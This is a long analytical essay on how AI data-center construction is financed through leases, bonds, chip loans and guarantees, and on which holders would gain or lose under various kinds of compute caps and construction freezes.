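Physical capacity has grown more slowly than the dollar figures. The research firm datacenterHawk estimates that hyperscalers' leased capacity rose from 37 gigawatts in 2025 to 52 in 2026, and the capacity they own from 30 to 39, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). The total rose by 36%, while unstarted leases nearly doubled in nine months, partly because some leases signed this year are for buildings that will open in the 2030s.

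### Counting the same money twice

Adding the columns together would count much of the money two or three times. At Hyperion, Meta's first four years of rent are in the lease column at $12.31 billion, and the $27.3 billion of Beignet notes belong in any count of AI debt. Adding the guarantee of about $28 billion would bring the total to about $67.6 billion, for a campus that costs $27 billion without chips. These amounts overlap because Meta's rent repays the notes, and Meta owes the guarantee only if it stops renting.

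Lease totals are also undiscounted, so they include interest that nobody has lent yet. The value today of a fixed yearly rent is

present value = *P* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

where *P* is the yearly rent, *r* the interest rate and *n* the number of years. Rent at the Michigan campus is probably about $1.69 billion a year. Over 17 years that adds up to $28.7 billion, but at the notes' 7.5% interest rate it is worth $15.9 billion today, almost exactly the campus's $16 billion budget. A 15-year lease discounted at 5.5% shrinks less, by about a third. If those two cases are typical, the $1.3 trillion of unstarted leases is worth somewhere between $725 billion and $875 billion, and less again once one allows for the wait before rent begins.

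Capital spending overlaps with both other measures. When Alphabet sells a bond and buys chips with the money, the same dollars count as both debt and capital spending. Some leases also count as capital spending once they begin, depending on how accountants classify them. According to techstock01's investment newsletter *Microsoft*, lease classification lowered Microsoft's capital spending forecast for 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing what the company planned to build.

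Microsoft had extended the assumed working life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. Under American accounting rules, a lease covering most of a building's life, in practice 75% or more, is a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capital spending. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it becomes an operating lease and no longer counts as capital spending.

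Analysts can also leave money out. The table excludes the roughly $19.5 billion that Entergy's ten plants and their transmission lines and batteries will cost, and any rent that Meta would pay at Hyperion after its first four-year leases end.

Morgan Stanley's tally of AI debt sold worldwide avoids most of these problems because it counts money when an investor lends it. By that tally, AI borrowers raised $216 billion in 2025 and $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $682 billion in 21 months. Some overlap remains, since a construction loan and the bond that later repays it may both be counted. It is still a much better guide to outsiders' money than the largest published figures, such as UBS's $3.5 trillion figure for hyperscalers' combined obligations, on and off their balance sheets.

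### Has each year brought in new holders?

In 2022 the outside funders were mostly landlords, their banks, and holders of ordinary shares or bonds in the hyperscalers. At least one new kind of funder has joined each year since, in deals of a billion dollars or more.

Magnetar and Blackstone lent against CoreWeave's chips in 2023. In 2024, Abu Dhabi's MGX joined BlackRock's infrastructure partnership, while GIC and CPP Investments took most of a venture with Equinix. These were the first very large AI deals, though GIC had been building data centers with Equinix since 2019. Google's first backstop, at Lake Mariner, and the Hyperion notes came in 2025. Entergy Louisiana's customers also became exposed that year, when regulators approved the first three gas plants.

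The guarantors' stake has grown especially fast. Alphabet's signed backstops of other companies' data center leases rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.0 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion in backstops.

In 2026 the hyperscalers turned to foreign markets for money. The five largest technology companies sold more investment-grade debt in euros in the first quarter than in all previous years combined, according to a trader at the fund manager Neuberger Berman quoted in Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI*. Hyperscalers also borrowed in pounds, yen, Swiss francs, and Canadian and Australian dollars. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond, the first from a technology company in decades, according to the Spanish business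 school IESE. In October, Meta began selling about $35 billion of new shares, with plans for another $60 billion (Meta, 2026).

So the claim holds if one counts kinds of funder, but the count depends on how the categories are defined. One insurer that bought the Hyperion notes in 2025 and a Meta-backed chip loan in 2026 would count in two categories. Many of the new holders in 2026 are savers in European bond funds, whose stakes are small. Technology companies make up 4.82% of Morningstar's index of eurozone corporate bonds. Someone with €10,000 in a fund that tracks the index has €482 in the sector, and would lose about €48 if all those bonds fell by 10%.

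There may also be few American institutions that have yet to buy AI debt. By October 2026, nearly every major mutual fund company, insurer and private equity firm had been buying it, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. Further growth in the United States would then mostly enlarge existing stakes. Larger stakes matter for the politics of a cap even if the number of kinds of investor stays the same, because a fund manager with 20% of its money in AI has more reason to lobby than one with 2%.

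### The fall in new lending

Sales of AI debt, including public bonds and private deals, peaked at $113 billion in June 2026 and fell to $23 billion in September. The Financial Times published these Morgan Stanley figures on October 12, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'빚투 폭증' 우려에 9월 AI 관련 부채조달액 절반 뚝*. In the American investment-grade market, which had supplied $306 billion in eight months, technology companies sold no AI bonds in September, usually one of the busiest months of the year.

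Most of the fall had happened earlier, between June and July, when borrowing dropped by about $66 billion, compared with about $24 billion between August and September. Morgan Stanley's total rose from about $236 billion at the end of May to $466 billion at the end of September. Subtracting June and September from that $230 billion increase leaves $94 billion for July and August together. Sales fell every month, and September's were less than half of August's, so July and August must each have been close to $47 billion. These estimates assume that Morgan Stanley has not since revised its May total.

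Morgan Stanley called September "a pause, not a retreat" in the report that 高 summarizes. It attributed the pause to companies' heavy borrowing before the summer, political and permitting trouble for new data centers, and higher interest rates that were forcing project developers to renegotiate. The Financial Times put more weight on investors' doubts about whether AI would be profitable. Morgan Stanley earns fees from arranging these sales, so it has some reason to prefer its own explanation.

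The evidence from July fits both explanations. Investors placed orders for nearly $5 of hyperscaler bonds for every dollar on sale in February, but less than $2 in July, according to figures from Apollo's chief economist reported by Fortune (2026). Over the same period, the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point. In July, Amazon had to add about 0.2 percentage points of yield to its longest bonds to sell $25 billion. A company that has already raised most of the year's money has good reason to wait, and weaker demand for its bonds gives it another.

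Riskier companies did most of the borrowing in September's few deals. Leveraged finance, which means lending to such companies, supplied about $14 billion of the month's $23 billion, and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank alone sold about $10 billion of junk bonds. If investors had simply become afraid to lend, the riskiest borrowers would normally have lost funding first, so the strongest companies could presumably still have sold bonds and mostly chose not to.

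Large debt sales resumed within weeks. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on October 29, its first major American debt sale in nine years, Protos reports. Meta followed with $15 billion in November, and SpaceX's chip notes raised about $44 billion. In June, Morgan Stanley had forecast nearly $570 billion of AI debt for the whole year. Reaching that total required another $104 billion after September, and these three deals raised $84 billion, so the year could still reach the forecast.

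### Harder terms in October and November

The more lasting change was in the cost and availability of credit. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, cites a Bank of America estimate that the spread on ten-year hyperscaler bonds had widened by about 0.5 percentage points during the year, compared with 0.2 points for strong industrial companies. Barclays found that the spread on risky AI debt had risen by more than 50% in six months.

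According to the same summary, bankers told Reuters that they were reluctant to finance more AI projects even with Google or Anthropic guaranteeing payment, partly because their books were already full. Lenders limit how much debt they will hold in one industry, so a bank at its limit has to refuse even good borrowers. Some of the bankers were also waiting to see what the November elections would mean for data centers.

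Companies with lower credit ratings had to pledge more collateral. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, considered a junk bond in September, dropped the idea in October and then borrowed $3.5 billion against collateral. EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley's strategists expected the four biggest hyperscalers to keep investing, while lower-rated companies would increasingly rely on secured loans and perhaps build less.

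Customers supplied some of the missing money. Daniel Roberts, who helps run the AI cloud company IREN, told investors in November that capital markets had become "more selective in the last few weeks", according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. One of IREN's new customers had agreed to pay about 90% of the cost of its chips in advance. A customer that prepays takes on a risk a chip lender would otherwise carry, and would probably have to sue to get its money back if a new law stopped IREN from delivering.

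The hardest case was Oracle's Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico. Oracle declared force majeure because the site could not get enough power, which put an $18 billion loan under strain, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *全球科技業AI相關舉債金額 9月劇減*. The campus's lenders faced a possible loss before any government had limited AI computing.

Older bonds fell in price too. In October the Hyperion notes traded just under 92 cents on the dollar, Hut 8's two bonds at about 94 and 92 cents, and the bonds for a Microsoft campus called Project Excalibur below 88 cents, according to Mint's *AI spending vs returns*. Most of the fall in the Hyperion notes probably doesn't reflect investors' doubts about AI.

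On the repayment schedule used earlier, a price of 92 cents on the dollar yields a new buyer about 7.5% a year, 0.9 percentage points more than the notes' 6.58% coupon. The matching Treasury yielded roughly 4.3% when Beignet sold the notes. By early October 2026, ten-year Treasuries yielded more than 5.3%, the highest since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*. A full-point rise in Treasury yields would by itself explain the fall in the price of the Hyperion notes.

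### What borrowers still owe

A fall in new lending does not reduce the debt that already exists. The stock grows whenever new borrowing exceeds repayments, even if new borrowing has fallen sharply:

debt next month = debt this month + new borrowing − repayments

NiftyTrader puts all debt tied to AI at $1.2 trillion in October 2025, on a broad definition that makes AI the largest sector of the investment-grade market. Adding the $466 billion that AI companies raised in 2026 gives about $1.67 trillion, though the two counts use different definitions. In September, the slowest month of the year, the companies borrowed $23 billion. At that pace, their total debt would shrink only if they were repaying it fast enough to clear it all in less than about six years. Most AI debt has a term of more than ten years, so the total was almost certainly still growing in September, even if the estimate is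 off by a fairly large amount.

Falling bond prices don't reduce the debt. Beignet owes $27.3 billion whether its notes trade at 92 cents on the dollar or 100. But a lower price changes how much each investor could still lose, since the one who sold at 92 has already taken a loss and the buyer has less money at risk.

Tenants also leased a record 13.5 gigawatts in North America in the third quarter, according to datacenterHawk, while debt sales collapsed. Many of their landlords still have to borrow to build. At the Michigan campus, the notes equal about 88% of the present value of the rent. If landlords borrowed the same share against all the hyperscalers' leases that have not yet started, they would need roughly $640 billion to $770 billion, some of which they have already raised. Tougher borrowing terms could stop some of those projects, which would leave the tenants short of computing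 power rather than money.

There was a small precedent in 2025. Between September and November, the spread on hyperscalers' bonds rose from 0.5 to 0.78 percentage points, and investors voiced much the same worries about overcapacity and debt. AI companies then borrowed more in the next five months than in all of 2025.

### Forecasts for 2027

Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from about $250 billion in their 2026 financial years, according to The Culled Criterion. The Straits Times gives Goldman's forecast as $1.2 trillion but doesn't explain what it covers. The two forecasts may be consistent, because they imply similar growth. Hyperscaler debt sales would rise 68%, and $1.2 trillion would be about 80% more than the technology sector's 2026 borrowing, assuming the sector keeps up its pace of $500 billion in nine months. The larger figure probably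 includes neoclouds, chip vehicles and other borrowers, though the newspaper may have confused borrowing with spending.

Morgan Stanley forecasts about $1.4 trillion of capital spending in 2027 by six companies, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, while other analysts forecast $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion on average. JPMorgan expected hyperscalers to generate about $725 billion of operating cash flow in 2026, which would grow to about $890 billion in 2027 at the 23% yearly rate that Epoch AI measured. Both spending forecasts exceed that amount, so the difference between them matters to lenders.

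| Capital spending in 2027 | Shortfall after operating cash flow |
|---|---|
| $1.0 trillion | about $110 billion |
| $1.1 trillion | about $210 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | about $510 billion |

Goldman's $420 billion is in the upper part of that range, so it fits a building program closer to Morgan Stanley's forecast than to the average. The sums are rough because companies can also sell shares, spend reserves or borrow to repay old bonds, and because JPMorgan may have counted fewer companies.

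All three banks arrange bond sales for technology companies and would earn more if the forecasts came true, but analysts' recent estimates have been too low. In November 2025, analysts expected the four largest companies' capital spending in 2026 to be a little over $400 billion. By June 2026, they expected $700 billion. Apollo, which also has a stake in these forecasts, expects hyperscalers to be about half of the ten largest borrowers in the American bond market by the end of the decade.

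Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but that AI customers will pay them no more than $3.6 trillion. According to Mint, Gartner also concluded that more than $4 trillion of assets could be exposed to write-downs through 2032. If Gartner is right, many of the people who lend in 2027 will lose money even without a compute cap.

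## What each kind of cap would cost each holder

A compute cap would add to those losses for some holders and reduce them for others, depending on what the cap limits, whether a site is finished, and what its tenant has promised. The entries in the table below are original judgments based on the contracts described earlier, not published estimates.

This section assumes that each cap is permanent, that tenants stay solvent, and that companies can still sell inference on permitted models. The facility cap exempts capacity that is operating or under construction. The freeze exempts finished sites but stops construction already under way. The cut makes operators switch off half their chips without compensation.

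| Holder | Training-run limit | Facility cap with grandfathering | Freeze on new sites | Cut in existing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler tenant | small loss if inference fills the site | loses room to expand there but can build elsewhere | gains on space at a fixed rent, loses on unfinished sites | large loss, because it still owes rent |
| SPV's bondholders | little while the tenant pays | almost nothing | nothing on finished sites, possibly a lot on unfinished ones | little until the lease ends |
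| SPV's equity owners | lower value when the lease ends | gain on exempt sites | gain if finished, may lose everything if not | lose most of the site's value after the lease |
| Chip lenders | lose if rents fall by more than about 14% | almost nothing, because chips can move | gain on running chips, lose on chips with no hall to go into | fast and heavy losses |
| Utility and its customers | little while the power contract runs | utility loses growth, customers avoid new plants | the same, unless plants are half built | customers may pay after the contract ends |
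| Sovereign owners | lose on shares in AI developers | gain on small and exempt sites | gain on finished sites, and more if only the US freezes | lose before lenders do |

### Who gains when sites become scarce

State elections have already provided a partial test of the third column. On November 3, 2026, Democrats who had campaigned for stricter data center regulation won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, according to Doan, Ford and Eckhouse in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* reports that Seema Shah, a strategist at Principal Asset Management, wrote afterwards that higher development costs could raise the value of sites that already had power and permits. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* similarly argues that a slowdown could help Amazon,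 Microsoft and Alphabet, because all three would have to spend less than they might have otherwise and none would fall behind by holding back.

The landlord may not collect the gain from a freeze. Suppose a hyperscaler rents a finished site for $1 billion a year, fixed for 15 years, and a freeze raises the market rent for such sites by 20%. The tenant saves $200 million a year against the market rent, which is worth about $1.8 billion today at a 7% discount rate. The landlord can charge more only when the lease ends, and ten years of the extra rent after that would be worth only about $500 million today.

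Bondholders gain less because their interest is fixed. Their bonds may become safer, and some investors told Reuters that a shortage of new bonds could support the price of old ones (The Standard, *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress*, 2026).

The wording of a freeze could remove the gain for owners of finished campuses. The federal moratorium bill introduced by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would also prohibit upgrades to existing projects until Congress passes AI legislation, according to S&P Global (2026). If "upgrading" includes replacing worn-out chips, a finished campus would earn less each year as its hardware aged. Lenders with loans secured by the old chips could benefit for a while, because newer chips could not displace them. If a freeze allowed replacements, owners would have more reason to remove old chips, because powered halls would be scarce.

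A facility cap would favor owners of many smaller sites. Aligned, which MGX and its partners agreed to buy, has 50 campuses that average about 100 megawatts each, including planned capacity. A 1-gigawatt limit would not restrict nearly all of these campuses, and they would gain customers who could no longer expand elsewhere. MGX could still lose money on its planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris if France adopted the same limit.

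### Bonds on finished sites and unfinished ones

Oracle would probably still owe its full rent in Michigan after a partial limit, but the price of the notes could fall. If investors began to demand a yield of 8.5% instead of 7.5%, notes repaid evenly over 17 years would drop from 100 cents on the dollar to about 93.5, a paper loss of roughly $900 million on $14 billion. Investors who held the notes to 2045 would lose nothing unless Oracle failed.

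Pimco's clients would bear much of the loss from that fall. Besides its $10 billion of those notes, Pimco bought about $18 billion of an earlier issue, apparently Hyperion's, and distributed it among its funds and partners, according to The Information.

The Michigan owners are paid last, but they too would lose less than that suggests. Their surplus of roughly $200 million a year over 17 years is worth about $1.9 billion at a 7.5% discount rate, and they invested $2 billion. If a cut in the stock of chips made the campus worthless in 2045, they would lose their profit but recover nearly all of their investment, as long as Oracle kept paying. Hyperion's owners have only four years of promised rent, so they depend much more on the guarantee.

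Unfinished sites are different because interest accumulates before any rent arrives. The extra cost of a delay is

cost = *D* × *c* × *t*

where *D* is the debt, *c* its interest rate and *t* the delay in years. Galaxy Helios, a 260-megawatt campus for CoreWeave near Lubbock, Texas, has $3.51 billion of bonds at 9.875%. Each quarter of delay costs about $87 million. Gordon Johnson of the investment adviser GLJ Research expected Texas projects with power but no state environmental permits to slip by 12 to 18 months, which would cost a project with Galaxy's debt between $350 million and $520 million. If the project's reserves ran out first, the bondholders would have to supply more money or accept less.

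Sina's *摩根士丹利：蓝潮冻结数据中心建设* (2026), a Chinese version of a market commentary, gives an estimate of $17.5 billion for the high-yield bonds exposed to new state restrictions. The headline names Morgan Stanley, but the bank supplied only the list of bonds and their delivery dates, and the commentator added trading prices and a map of the election results.

The calculation starts with 20 bonds worth $45.6 billion. They finance 4,063 megawatts, of which developers had delivered 468. Ten of the bonds, worth about $24.3 billion, pay for sites wholly or partly in states whose governorships had just changed party. The commentator then removed projects due to finish before the Texas legislature's session ends on May 31, 2027, and those whose rent starts on a fixed date, which left five bonds.

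That total is the face value of bonds whose projects might be late, and the expected loss is much smaller. Two of the five bonds, worth $8.39 billion, finance a site in Nevada, which the Texas legislature's timetable does not affect. The investment bank Jefferies understood that the pause proposed by Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, would exempt projects under construction. At the average interest rate on the Galaxy and Nevada bonds, a year's delay to all five projects would cost about $1.3 billion, or 7% of what they owe.

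Bond prices fit the prediction that lenders to unfinished sites lose first. The later a building was due, the further its bonds had generally fallen. The seven bonds that the commentator ranked as most at risk had dropped about five points since late September, nearly four times as much as the others. But the price drop was one of the four ranking criteria, so that comparison is partly circular.

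Politics also explains less than the headline suggests. The cheapest bond, at 84.25 cents on the dollar, was for a campus in Oklahoma, where the governorship did not change party. The campus's tenant is the trading firm Jane Street, and the building is not due to be finished until October 2028. Investors seem to have been charging for long construction periods wherever the site was.

A few lenders have avoided the cost of delay through leases that move it to the tenant. The rent on a 50-megawatt SoftBank site in Austin, for example, starts in December whether or not the building is ready, according to Rallies' *Data-Center Developer Sells $999M 9% Junk Bonds for 50MW SoftBank-Leased Facility*. Barclays counted 27 data center bonds across all ratings, of which only four had fixed rent dates and two were for fully operating sites.

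Banks can also be stuck with loans they expected bond investors to repay. QTS, Blackstone's data center company, sought $800 million to refinance five-year bank debt but cut the sale by about 60%, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. The banks kept the loan. A freeze that frightened bond buyers would leave many construction lenders in the same position, even at sites the law exempted.

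The cost of a freeze depends mainly on whether it stops work already under way. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts 121 gigawatts of new American capacity from 2027 to 2030, and about 19 gigawatts of that (16%) still needs approval. Builders had already started or roofed about half of the 109 gigawatts planned for 2027 and 2028. Those roughly 55 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion to build, excluding chips, at Epoch AI's typical price. If developers have spent half of that, a halt to construction would strand up to $380 billion, while a halt to permits would mostly strand land, deposits and design work.

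Nearly all existing state moratoriums are of the milder kind. Rystad expects a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity, or more than 10 if the state extends it for a year. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030, so these pauses are a weak guide to what a permanent national freeze would cost.

### Would a limit on training leave spending intact?

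Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down. GlobalCapital's *Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe* replied that capital spending would continue even if all research stopped, because people and companies would go on adopting AI and serving them would need more chips, buildings and power. If that is right, the losses in the first column of the table are close to zero for everyone except shareholders in AI developers.

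The argument is plausible for buildings, since a hall suited to training can also run finished models (inference), but GlobalCapital gives no figure for the share of computing that training uses. Chip lenders have less room for error. After a training limit, inference would have to replace enough of the lost demand to keep rents from falling more than about 14%, the most that the chip loan in the earlier example could withstand.

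Prices for AI services could rise or fall. GlobalCapital expects customers to look for the cheapest adequate model. If the best models stopped improving and cheaper ones caught up, that would reduce earnings from inference. But the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose would stop newcomers from training models as large as today's biggest, so companies that already owned those models would face less competition for a time. Better algorithms would slowly reduce that advantage, since Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to become more capable each year.

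Anthropic has told investors it could spend up to $895.4 billion on computing power in coming years, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*. If it planned to spend much of that on training, a training cap would hurt landlords and chip lenders who expect new contracts, while existing leases backed by a hyperscaler would be safer.

### Why chip lenders are safe from one cap and badly exposed to another

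A facility cap would cost chip lenders very little if the borrower could move the chips to a smaller site. Moving them would require spare powered space, which was scarce in 2026, so a sudden cap could leave chips idle for months.

A cut in the existing stock is far worse for them. In the same loan example, yearly rent is $460 million, running costs are $175 million and the loan payment is $220 million. If the law makes the vehicle switch off half its chips, the customer pays only for the other half, and rent falls to $230 million. If half of the running costs fall in line with the number of chips, total running costs drop to $131 million. The vehicle then has $99 million left, which covers less than half of the loan payment.

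A long contract, normally the lender's main protection, would make the shortfall worse by holding the vehicle to its old price until the contract ended. Switching off half the world's AI chips would presumably raise rents for the rest. If the vehicle could charge 40% more, which is within the range of increases CoreWeave reported for older chips in one quarter of 2026, it would have $191 million after costs and fall only $29 million short.

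The losses would also be uneven. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the cut falls on hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. Under that rule, a large campus with a cooperative owner could probably keep running and earn more from its chips, while lenders to scattered small clusters might lose heavily.

### Why a utility and its customers can want different things

If a facility cap were adopted before Entergy built the seven extra gas plants for Hyperion, Entergy's shareholders would lose roughly $730 million in profit in the first full year. Other customers would lose the surplus Entergy expects from Meta's payments, but avoid the roughly $3.4 billion that would remain unpaid after Meta's 20-year contract.

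If the same cap were adopted after construction, the cost of the plants would already be in customers' bills. Meta would still owe minimum charges unless its confidential contract releases it when the law changes. Customers would pay whatever cost remained when the contract ended. In Wisconsin, electricity customers already owe nearly $1 billion, mostly for power plants that utilities closed early, according to *The AI Stranded Asset Problem*, a Bad Habitus blog post that cites local reporting.

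Better contracts would reduce that risk. Rystad Energy reports that Virginia will require large users to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt on contracts signed from January 2027. That is up to $1.5 billion for a 1-gigawatt campus, or about 60% of the cost of a gigawatt of Entergy's proposed gas plants.

### How much Hyperion would have at stake in 2027, 2029 and 2033

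The money exposed to a facility cap is the capital spent or irrevocably committed, on the day of adoption, for capacity above the limit:

exposure = *b* × max(0, *B* − *L*) + *h* × max(0, *H* − *L*) + *u*

*L* is the limit in gigawatts. *B* is the building capacity that investors have paid for or cannot cancel, and *H* is the same measure for chips. *b* and *h* are the costs of buildings and chips per gigawatt. *u* is the part of the utility's spending that serves capacity above the limit. The formula measures exposure before any exemption, so exempting all committed capacity would reduce the loss to zero.

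For a 1-gigawatt cap on Hyperion, the estimates assume that:

- the cap takes effect on January 1 and Meta carries out its 5-gigawatt plan until then;
- buildings cost $13.1 billion per gigawatt, the first phase's rate, and chips cost $30 billion, Epoch AI's typical figure;
- at the start of 2027, investors have committed only the first phase of 2.064 gigawatts, and Meta can still cancel its chip orders;
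- by the start of 2029, Meta has also committed half of the remaining 2.936 gigawatts of buildings and has bought chips for the whole first phase;
- the rest of the campus opens in two equal parts, at the start of 2030 and of 2031, with new chips in each;
- Entergy's three approved plants and their transmission line count from 2027, and the seven proposed plants with their lines and batteries count from 2029;
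- owners recover the cost of chips evenly over five years, buildings over 20 and power plants over 30;
- an average share of the campus, with old and new equipment mixed, lies above the limit.

| Cap adopted at the start of | Buildings | Chips | Entergy's plants and lines | Total spent or committed | Total not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $14 billion | none | $2 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion |
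| 2029 | $33 billion | $32 billion | $16 billion | $81 billion | $81 billion |
| 2033 | $52 billion | $120 billion | $16 billion | $188 billion | about $103 billion |

Delaying a cap from 2027 to 2029 adds about $32 billion a year to the exposure at this one campus. Delaying it from 2029 to 2033 adds about $27 billion a year in total spending, but only about $6 billion a year in money that owners have not yet recovered, because the first chips would be nearly worn out. The faster rise in unrecovered money would resume when Meta replaced those chips.

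The 2027 figure is the least certain. If Meta has already irrevocably committed the rest of its $50 billion budget, the exposure would be up to $23 billion higher. Exposure depends on the cap's limit as much as its date. In the spring of 2026, Ohio lawmakers were considering a ban on building data centers above 25 megawatts, according to MUFG's *AI and US Midterm Elections* (2026). If a limit that low applied to existing sites, it would expose nearly all of the $27 billion first phase.

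The likely loss is also smaller than the exposure, because owners could move chips above the limit elsewhere. If they recovered 70% of the remaining value of those chips and 20% of that of the buildings, the loss excluding Entergy would be about $11 billion in 2027, $36 billion in 2029 and $49 billion in 2033. The loss still jumps before 2029, but its later growth is modest.

A cap in 2027 would cause the smallest total loss but might be the worst for Hyperion's bondholders. The buildings would be unfinished, Meta's leases would not have started, and the guarantee would cover only departures after operations begin. The outside owners also have little equity to absorb losses. IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of about $3 billion for Blue Owl's stake. An $11 billion loss would wipe out that equity and reach the bondholders,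 unless Meta has promised to finish the buildings or pay anyway. By 2033 the guarantee would cover the bondholders, and Meta would bear most of the loss through its chips and the expansion.

Elsewhere, a 1-gigawatt cap would have affected almost no data centers running in 2026. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) reports that the largest operating data center was 750 megawatts in Texas and 243 in Virginia. The largest planned sites were 7,650 megawatts in Texas and 2,400 in Virginia. In those two states, most of the exposure to such a cap would come from unfinished construction.

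Funding may be less steady than in these figures. Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing to reach $685 billion in 2027 and then fall by 23% in 2028, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. Karen Choi, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, told Reuters that political uncertainty was unlikely to change 2027 much, because many projects were under way, but could affect 2028 to 2030. If she is right, a cap proposed in 2027 would come after investors had already committed to many projects, but it might deter later commitments even before it became law.

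### Ways to lower the cost

Grandfathering is the simplest way to spare existing investors, but it weakens the cap. If a law in 2029 exempted all committed capacity, Hyperion could keep about 3.5 gigawatts under a 1-gigawatt limit. The promise of an exemption also encourages people to qualify for it. Rystad Energy notes that some Texas developers have reason to file early for permits that would let them clear land before a new pause. Lawmakers could discourage this by exempting only work already under way when they introduced the bill.

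A notice period would cost the government little, and it would reduce losses on chips more than losses on buildings. On the assumptions above, about $45 billion of the cost of chips above Hyperion's limit would still be unrecovered at the start of 2033. Three years' notice would reduce that to zero, but would reduce the unrecovered cost of the buildings only from $44 billion to $36 billion. Lenders on five-year schedules would also recover most of their money during the notice period. This works only if the law stops owners from installing replacement chips above the limit during that period, because otherwise some would respond to the notice by buying early.

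Compensation would cost more the later a cap was imposed. At Hyperion, compensating every holder except the utility for unrecovered investment above the limit would cost about $14 billion in 2027 and $89 billion in 2033. If a payment for the lost capacity counted toward the property's fair value, it would reduce what Meta owed under its guarantee, so taxpayers would be paying a debt that Meta had agreed to carry, even if the government had not intended this. A government could avoid this by paying the lenders directly, and only for losses that no tenant or guarantor covered.

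A levy on exempt capacity could help compensate people whose sites the freeze stopped, since the owners of that capacity gain from scarcity. In the example of the finished site, the freeze was worth $1.8 billion to the tenant and about $500 million to the landlord. The levy would be hard to set fairly because nobody can observe what rents would have been without the freeze, and setting it too high would turn the exempt owners into opponents of the freeze.

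The chips would be the hardest assets to convert to other uses. Bad Habitus argues that scientific computing, weather modeling and similar work could absorb only some of the capacity, though it offers no measurements. Buildings and grid connections could serve new users in some cases, with further spending. Inference is the only alternative use near the right scale, so a cap that permits it would already preserve most of the value that conversion could save.

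Power plants connected to the grid have the best chance of being reused, because other customers can use their electricity. Reuse is harder in Texas, where Rystad Energy expects about half of planned capacity to generate its own power, some of it at sites with no grid connection. A gas plant at such a site would need a new transmission line before anyone else could buy its output.

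## Whether holders oppose limits in practice

In late September 2026, Blackstone, OpenAI and SoftBank joined several construction unions in a campaign to prevent data center moratoriums. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed a call to slow the development of AI. Who would lose money under a cap is therefore a poor guide to who will fight one. A holder who expects a loss can also sell, charge more for the next loan, or decide that the limit is worth the loss.

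### The argument that investment resists limits

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the power of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that Microsoft, Google and Meta have spent so much on AI that they need it to be profitable. By its figures, a few technology companies also make up more than 30% of the S&P 500 stock index, so a collapse in AI would drag down the rest of the market. AI Now says this gives the government a reason to help with subsidies, federal land and contracts. That help pays for more building, which gives the government more to protect. AI Now thinks the companies want to become too big to fail, with taxpayers and electricity customers bearing the cost.

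Gregory Unruh described a similar loop in energy in *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000). American regulators allowed electric utilities a reliable return, so the utilities built more plants. Bigger plants made power cheaper, customers found new uses for it, and the extra demand justified more plants. Engineers, unions, lenders and government departments grew up around the system and had reasons to keep it. Entergy's plants in Louisiana fit this description almost exactly, including the use of fossil fuel.

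*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale, 2021) treats climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as coal plants, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property. Owners draw political influence from the value of their assets. A law that makes a coal plant worth less leaves its owner with less money to fight the next law, so owners who could lose everything fight hardest and start early.

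Neither work measured how much opposition an extra dollar of investment produces. Both are theories illustrated with examples, so they can't support a forecast of how many Senate votes a cap would lose if another $100 billion of campuses were built. They are more useful for suggesting where to look for opposition. Unruh's theory points to the institutions around a campus, such as utilities, unions and local governments, while Colgan, Green and Hale's points to owners who could lose everything, such as the developer of a half-built site under a freeze.

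AI campuses also differ from fossil fuel assets in several ways. A coal plant can run for 40 years or more, while most of a campus's cost is chips that last about five. A coal plant has almost no use under a ban on burning coal, but a campus can still sell inference under a limit on training runs, and a freeze makes finished sites more valuable. Some owners of AI sites would therefore gain from a limit, which is rarely true of oil and coal companies.

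Fossil fuels also had decades to become part of daily life, through cars, furnaces and mining jobs. Data centers are unpopular and employ few people once they are running. Axios' *The new existential threat to AI* reports that only 27% of voters in a June Echelon Insights poll said they would support an AI data center in their community, the lowest figure for any project in the poll, including a nuclear plant.

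Some managers who finance data centers also run funds that lend to software companies threatened by AI. A compute cap that slowed AI might protect the software loans but hurt the data center loans, so it is hard to predict whether such a manager would oppose it.

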